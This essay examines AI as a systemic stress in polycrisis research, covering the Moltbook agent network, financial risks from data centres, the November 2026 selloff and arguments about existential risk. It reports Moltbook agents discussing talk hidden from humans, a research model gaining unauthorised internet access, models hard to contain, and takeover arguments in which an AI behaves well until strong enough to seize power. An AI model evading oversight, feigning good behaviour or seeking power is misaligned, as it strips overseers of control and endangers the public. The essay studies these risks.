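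Hyper-connection sets in when the links between a system's parts carry more than the parts can handle, so that failures cascade. An early example may be Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that run on language models and carry out tasks for their users). It opened in late January 2026, and *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that more than 2.8 million agents had signed up by late February. Collins and Boulos write that researchers found they could have taken control of the site within minutes. Collins and Boulos also warn of future viruses that pass from one agent to another. Homogenisation would make such a virus worse, because if many agents run on the same few models, a trick that fools one agent will probably fool the rest.

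As power disperses, small groups can now disrupt whole societies. Collins and Boulos mention two bombers who used ChatGPT to plan an attack in California in 2025. Almost anyone can use the best AI models, but AI also concentrates a different kind of power, since very few companies can build them.

Reducing concentration can make hyper-connection worse. Collins and Boulos want laws to guarantee that any agent can communicate with any other, so that customers are not trapped with one supplier. This would help against concentration, but it would also remove barriers between companies' agents. Lawrence and colleagues recommend buffers and firebreaks against hyper-connection, and these barriers are firebreaks, whatever the companies' motives. Collins and Boulos do not discuss this trade-off.

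### Level with climate heating?

In the 2025 report's conclusion, Lawrence and colleagues count how many of the nine global systems each stress affects. AI, climate heating, changing energy supply and ideological fragmentation tie for first with six each. The authors say the count reveals the breadth "(but not severity)" of the effects. It therefore cannot show that AI is as dangerous as climate heating. For example, a possible rise in food prices from data centres' water use adds one to AI's total, and worldwide harvest losses from heat and drought also add just one to climate heating's.

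Even as a measure of breadth, the count depends heavily on how the authors coded their material. They say data centres could more than double their carbon emissions by 2030, yet they do not count climate among the systems AI affects. They mention terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, yet they do not count health. They also write elsewhere in the report that climate heating damages energy production, worsens geopolitical instability and may contribute to political decay, but they do not count these effects.

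| Stress | Systems counted | Other systems that the report's text connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate heating | Climate, ecology, health, economy, food, infrastructure | Energy, world order, social order and governance |
| Propagation of AI | Infrastructure, economy, world order, social order and governance, energy, food | Climate, health |

With these additions, climate heating affects all nine systems and AI affects eight. A stricter coder who rejected the argument about food would give AI only five. The tie at six therefore depends partly on coding choices. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, draws the boundaries differently and includes environmental harm among its 13 categories of risk from AI. The scores also depend on the choice of systems. If the 2025 report had kept the information system that the 2024 paper mentions, AI and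 ideological fragmentation would presumably both have scored seven.

It is more useful to count the stresses on each system. AI is one of 12 stresses on the economy, out of 14 in total, but one of only four on infrastructure and one of only four on energy. These counts don't measure severity, but they suggest where AI has most changed the range of threats that planners have to consider.

### Is AI too fast to be a stress?

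In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which humans could solve every environment. The best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

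Eight months is too short for a stress and too long for a trigger, which lasts weeks at most. The Institute's model has no category for changes that take months. Lawrence classed the flight of Syrian refugees to Europe as a trigger, though it also took months.

AI arguably satisfies the criterion as Lawrence and colleagues word it, because it has been developing for decades and will go on doing so, but their model needs stresses to be slow as well as long. In the 2024 guide, Lawrence and colleagues say that stresses are "somewhat predictable" because they move slowly. AI has not been very predictable. The experts' forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey only a year before. The picture of the ball and the basin has the same requirement, because according to the guide the basin can change shape "only slowly". If it can become much shallower within a year, an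 analyst who measured it last year may not know how big a shock the system can now withstand.

A better reply is that society adopts AI much more slowly than AI improves. The Institute calls its stress the "propagation" of artificial intelligence, and a model's test score does not by itself strain any system. Firms have to reorganise their work before they can replace many employees, and data centres take years to plan, build and connect to the grid. Analysts can follow these changes much as they follow an ageing population. The reply largely succeeds for the economy and energy.

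Slow adoption offers less protection where AI spreads as software. Moltbook grew from no agents to millions in about a month. That did little harm, and Collins and Boulos say that much of what the agents posted was role-play or the work of human intruders, but it shows how fast agents can spread when signing up takes almost no effort. A hacker can also use a new model on the day of its release, while the hospital under attack may take years to replace its old computers. And slow adoption only delays the first installation. Once a bank has built a language model into its operations, its supplier can replace that model with a far more capable one overnight.

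The spread of AI fits best as a stress in the Institute's own model, while particular AI events can be triggers. In the guide, a stress can produce a trigger in the same system, as when accumulating greenhouse gases cause the extreme weather that tips an ecosystem into crisis. An attack on a poorly defended power grid using a new AI model would follow the same pattern. A sudden military breakthrough might too, if a rival government panicked.

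This preserves the classification but weakens the practical case for watching stresses. The executive summary of the Global Risk Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) advises financial firms to use indicators of stress to see when a system is nearing a threshold, so that they can intervene earlier. For climate heating, the indicators include long records of temperature and emissions. For AI, the full report recommends mainly databases of incidents and cyberattacks, plus an index of safety efforts at seven AI companies. Incident databases record harm after it has happened. None of these sources tracks how capable the models are or how many essential services depend on them, the two measures that would show a system becoming less stable before a trigger pushed it into crisis.

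## Could AI cause a catastrophe on its own, or only by worsening other crises?

The Cascade Institute's researchers accept that AI could threaten human existence directly, but they have written far more about how it could spread trouble between systems people already depend on. Collins's June 2026 paper on Canadian finance examines how this could affect firms such as banks and insurers, and sorts their risks into operational, investment and downstream ones.

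Operational risks come from using AI in daily work. Canadian financial firms use it to score borrowers, trade, process claims and detect fraud, mostly on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Diesel generators can keep a data centre running for some hours, but not through a blackout lasting days. AI agents can also make mistakes that are hard to trace or reverse. In March 2026 an agent at Meta caused a large leak of user data. A month later Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found thousands of security flaws across every major operating system, and the US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair held an urgent meeting with bank heads.

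A firm can also lose money on AI without using it. Seven technology companies make up over 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so an ordinary index fund is partly a bet on AI. Four of the seven planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and the industry increasingly borrows to build it. Some AI companies invest in the firms that buy their hardware, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Collins compares the boom to the railway bubbles of the nineteenth century and the dot-com bubble of the 1990s, when the technology largely fulfilled its promise but many investors lost heavily first. He sensibly concludes that a firm can prepare for a crash without deciding whether AI is a bubble.

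Downstream risks reach financial firms through politics, jobs and international relations. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips. Mass layoffs could leave people unable to repay their mortgages. Local opposition is already delaying data centres, and a study Collins cites found that it blocked or stalled at least $156 billion of American projects in 2025. He thinks firms are least prepared for downstream risks, which may also prove the most serious.

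### A drought in six steps

Collins illustrates how the three kinds of risk can combine by describing a drought that eventually leads to a fall in share prices. He does not label the steps, but the Institute's terms fit them fairly well.

| Step | What happens | In the Institute's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drought hits a major data-centre region, cutting the supply of cooling water just as air conditioning strains the grid | Trigger |
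| 2 | Data centres reduce their operations, and customers begin to doubt that cloud services are reliable | Domino effect, from climate to infrastructure |
| 3 | The drought persists, and financial services that depend on AI get worse | Domino effect, from infrastructure to the economy |
| 4 | The public notices how much water and power AI uses; opposition grows and governments restrict water use and new projects | Domino effect, from infrastructure to politics |
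| 5 | Investors lower their forecasts for data-centre growth, and shares in the sector fall | Trigger, acting on a market that high valuations had already made unstable |
| 6 | The fall spreads through index funds and similar holdings | Stress: concentrated investment spreads the loss |

The first label is the least certain, because the Institute's 2025 report on global stresses uses droughts lasting several seasons as an example of a stress, since they leave a forest ready to burn. A drought that shuts down data centres after one dry summer would be closer to a trigger, though still slower than triggers are in the model.

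Collins has evidence for several of the links. About a quarter of today's data centres, and nearly a third of those under construction, are in regions where analysts expect water to become scarcer by 2050. In 2021 Google's data centres used 29 per cent of the water consumed in The Dalles, Oregon. Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 disrupted banking and payments there, so the link from data centres to banks is also real. However, the scenario omits the possibility that a large cloud company could move work from a dry region to a wetter one.

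Collins gives no probability for any step or for the whole chain. The whole chain is less likely than its least likely step. As an illustration, if each of the last five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, only about one drought in thirty would lead to the final step. Without some estimate of these probabilities, a bank cannot tell whether to prepare for this scenario or a different one.

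The chain is also a series of domino effects rather than an inter-systemic feedback, because nothing in step 6 worsens the drought, the water shortage or the political opposition. If Collins had drawn a feedback loop, it might well have been a dampening one, because lower share prices would make new data centres harder to finance, and fewer data centres would use less water.

In this scenario, the AI software works as its makers intended until the water runs short. The harm comes from how much people have staked on it.

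### The fall in November 2026

Part of the scenario soon happened without a drought. On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, an index of semiconductor companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent during the day. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 9 per cent. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the fall mainly to the Democrats' victory, which investors feared would delay the construction of data centres. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI infrastructure companies to raise money, and investors doubted that the heavy spending on AI would pay off. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

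Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that voters had backed candidates and ballot measures to limit data centres. One fund manager interviewed by Reuters expected more resistance because data centres strain power grids and water systems. These events resemble steps 4 to 6 of Collins's scenario, with an election in place of the drought. Political opposition was enough to upset the market while the data centres were still running normally.

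Collins deserves some credit for warning in June that moratoriums and slower permits could undermine the value of investments in data centres, since investors sold five months later for much the same reason. His broader warning about a market fall is harder to get wrong. He listed disappointing earnings, a technological setback, regulation and the state of the economy as possible causes, then added "or some other factor", so almost any fall would have fitted.

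One such fall can confirm that political opposition can move AI shares quickly. It can't show how often this will happen, whether a drought would have the same effect, or how much of the fall the election caused, since interest rates and doubts about profits also contributed. The fall was also not a crisis as the Institute defines one. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted data-centre company, did reach a record, which was an early sign of trouble beyond the stock market. But the fall would have to affect lending, pensions or jobs to test the later and more dangerous part of the argument.

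### AI as a direct danger

In the 2025 report for the Global Risk Institute, Lawrence and colleagues call existential risk from AI "non-negligible" and write that it could come "by abrupt catastrophe or through cumulative processes". They don't estimate the risk or explain how either might happen.

Collins spends about a page and a half on the subject. He calls artificial general intelligence, which would match people, and superintelligence, which would surpass them, "low-probability scenarios" that are still worth considering because so much is at stake. He does not say how low the probability is or how he arrived at it, and he reports that experts disagree about when such systems might arrive. He treats a widely publicised loss of control over an AI system mainly as a possible shock to financial markets. This focus is reasonable in a paper for banks, but it leaves out most of the harm.

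Markets have so far reacted little to such warnings. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 0.6 per cent on 14 September 2026 after executives of AI companies called for a slowdown in development. On 5 November, when the threat was to data-centre construction, the index was down more than 5 per cent by midday. Share prices are a poor guide to extreme risks in any case, because they reflect expected profits and no investor would survive to profit from correctly predicting human extinction.

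Other evidence from late 2026 makes the phrase "low-probability" harder to defend. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it would be safe to release their companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It also reported that both companies had models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

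Neither account establishes that a model is about to take over the world, and the pause shows that a company can still stop its own work. But the employees know these models better than almost anyone outside, and the difficulty they describe already exists. It arose inside the laboratories, and no crisis in another system triggered it.

Collins had discussed the danger of a takeover earlier in the year, in the op-ed he wrote with the lawyer and computer scientist Matt Boulos about Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The agents had founded religions and discussed how to talk without humans watching, and some technologists saw this as the beginning of a "takeoff", in which AI improves itself until nobody can control it. Collins and Boulos agree that a takeoff would be an existential risk, but argue that Moltbook was not one because the agents were acting out science fiction from their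 training data. They argue that "the most imminent threat is chaos and lack of accountability", and want laws that hold AI developers and users responsible for direct harm.

They are probably right about Moltbook, but the most imminent threat need not be the worst. Their test for the worst threat is also doubtful. They describe a takeoff as the moment when AI becomes self-aware and starts to improve itself, and they take some comfort from the finding that the agents were not self-aware. Collins's later paper also includes self-awareness in its definition of general intelligence. But a system could escape control without being conscious. It needs a goal that conflicts with what people want and enough skill to get around their precautions, and researchers can test for both without settling whether it is conscious. Even an agent that is only imitating a rogue AI can do damage if it has someone's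 passwords.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The 2025 report takes its two kinds of existential risk from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Decisive risk is the conventional kind, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, usually seen as ethical or social risks rather than existential ones, that build up until together they cross a critical threshold.

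The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes fits the Institute's picture of a ball in a valley. A decisive catastrophe is a shock large enough to knock the ball out of even a deep valley. In an accumulative one, the valley becomes so shallow that an ordinary shock is enough. The Institute's method of tracking slow stresses suits the accumulative kind much better, because the economy and the food supply might show little sign of a decisive catastrophe beforehand.

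*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out one accumulative route to catastrophe in detail. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. Bales then argues that AI will cause several different harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth; that these will make one another much worse; and that the combined harm could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

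The second part depends on a general mechanism. Some of these harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest, and Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
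- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales then describes three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a few states, companies or people gain extreme power and keep it. AI could make such power unusually durable, since a ruler with autonomous weapons depends less on soldiers who might refuse to fire. In the second, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind their competitors. The systems might then pursue easily measured goals, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare, and people would struggle to regain control. The third route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves.

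On these routes, AI could start all the harms itself, without a war, pandemic or financial crash already under way, and no single harm would have to be fatal. In Bales's model, AI would both cause the crises and worsen them, so the model falls between the two possibilities in this section's title.

Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate. Bales compares the approach to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail, and deliberately leaves aside the benefits of AI and most interactions that would reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI properly, which would prevent other harms. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Its last part is the most speculative, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and societies have recovered from terrible damage before. But some of the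 evidence has grown stronger since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. The paper describes the hacking abilities of language models as "rudimentary", but Anthropic announced the Mythos findings only 14 months later.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader framework. It covers catastrophes on the scale of the death of a tenth of humanity and separates four contributions to the risk. A hazard is the event or process that could start the harm. Vulnerability determines how badly a system suffers from it. Amplification makes the damage much larger than the direct impact. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change, as when people forget an older way of doing something and later lose the technology that replaced it.

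Arnscheidt and colleagues list advanced AI, along with nuclear weapons and climate change, as a hazard that arises within human society. They also argue that reliance on complicated technology makes society more vulnerable, and they expect the use of AI in farming to deepen that reliance. On their account, AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before it matches human intelligence, by destabilising economies or adding to biological and nuclear dangers. They point out that research on polycrisis and related ideas has rarely covered AI or other hazards besides climate change. The Institute's 2025 report, published after this criticism, does little to address it on existential risk.

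### Does a takeover need a crisis first?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) examine a two-premise argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise involves a prior crisis. The usual reason for believing the second is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to take power and stop us from interfering.

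If such a system were far more capable than the people guarding it, good institutions might not save them. It could behave well until it was strong enough to win, so even a well-run government would see no reason to act. Stability might even help the system. A prosperous, peaceful society can afford more data centres and has less reason to distrust a technology that seems to be working, so it may give AI control of more things sooner. A takeover could also begin inside one company, before any outside institution knew there was a problem.

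In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that this debate considers too narrow a range of causes and that the two-premise model needs to be more complicated. This is a fair criticism of the model as a guide to all existential risk from AI, but it does not weaken the case for a sudden takeover, because a slow route to catastrophe does not rule out a sudden one.

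Bales replies more directly that, in a society already in polycrisis, AI could take over with less capability and a weaker drive for power than the traditional argument requires. That argument needs AI that is extremely capable and so eager for power that it will take great risks to get it, and one can doubt that anyone will build such a system. But if a few powerful people or companies have handed most of their decisions to AI, the systems begin with much of the power they would otherwise have to seize. Attempting a takeover then requires less skill and carries less risk, so even a system with a weaker drive for power might try. A divided society with exhausted institutions would also be slower to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Bales offers this only as a reason to think a takeover is more likely to succeed during a polycrisis, not as an independent argument for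 expecting one.

The two positions are compatible and differ mainly on how large an advantage AI will gain and how quickly. If the advantage is moderate, working institutions could decide the outcome, and Bales's reply is strong. If it is overwhelming, institutions would matter mostly before AI gains it, while governments and companies can still decide whether to build the system, how to test it and when to stop. Bales largely excludes this second case by assuming that change won't be very rapid and that agents won't have unlimited ambitions.

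A crisis could also make a takeover less likely. Bales accepts that a polycrisis might make people more wary of AI, but doubts that this would make up for the damage to their ability to act. The fall in AI shares suggests that a crisis could also slow AI development, because investors who have just lost half their money in one data-centre company are less willing to fund another. An international crisis might make a takeover more likely if governments that feared one another cut short safety tests to get new military systems into use.
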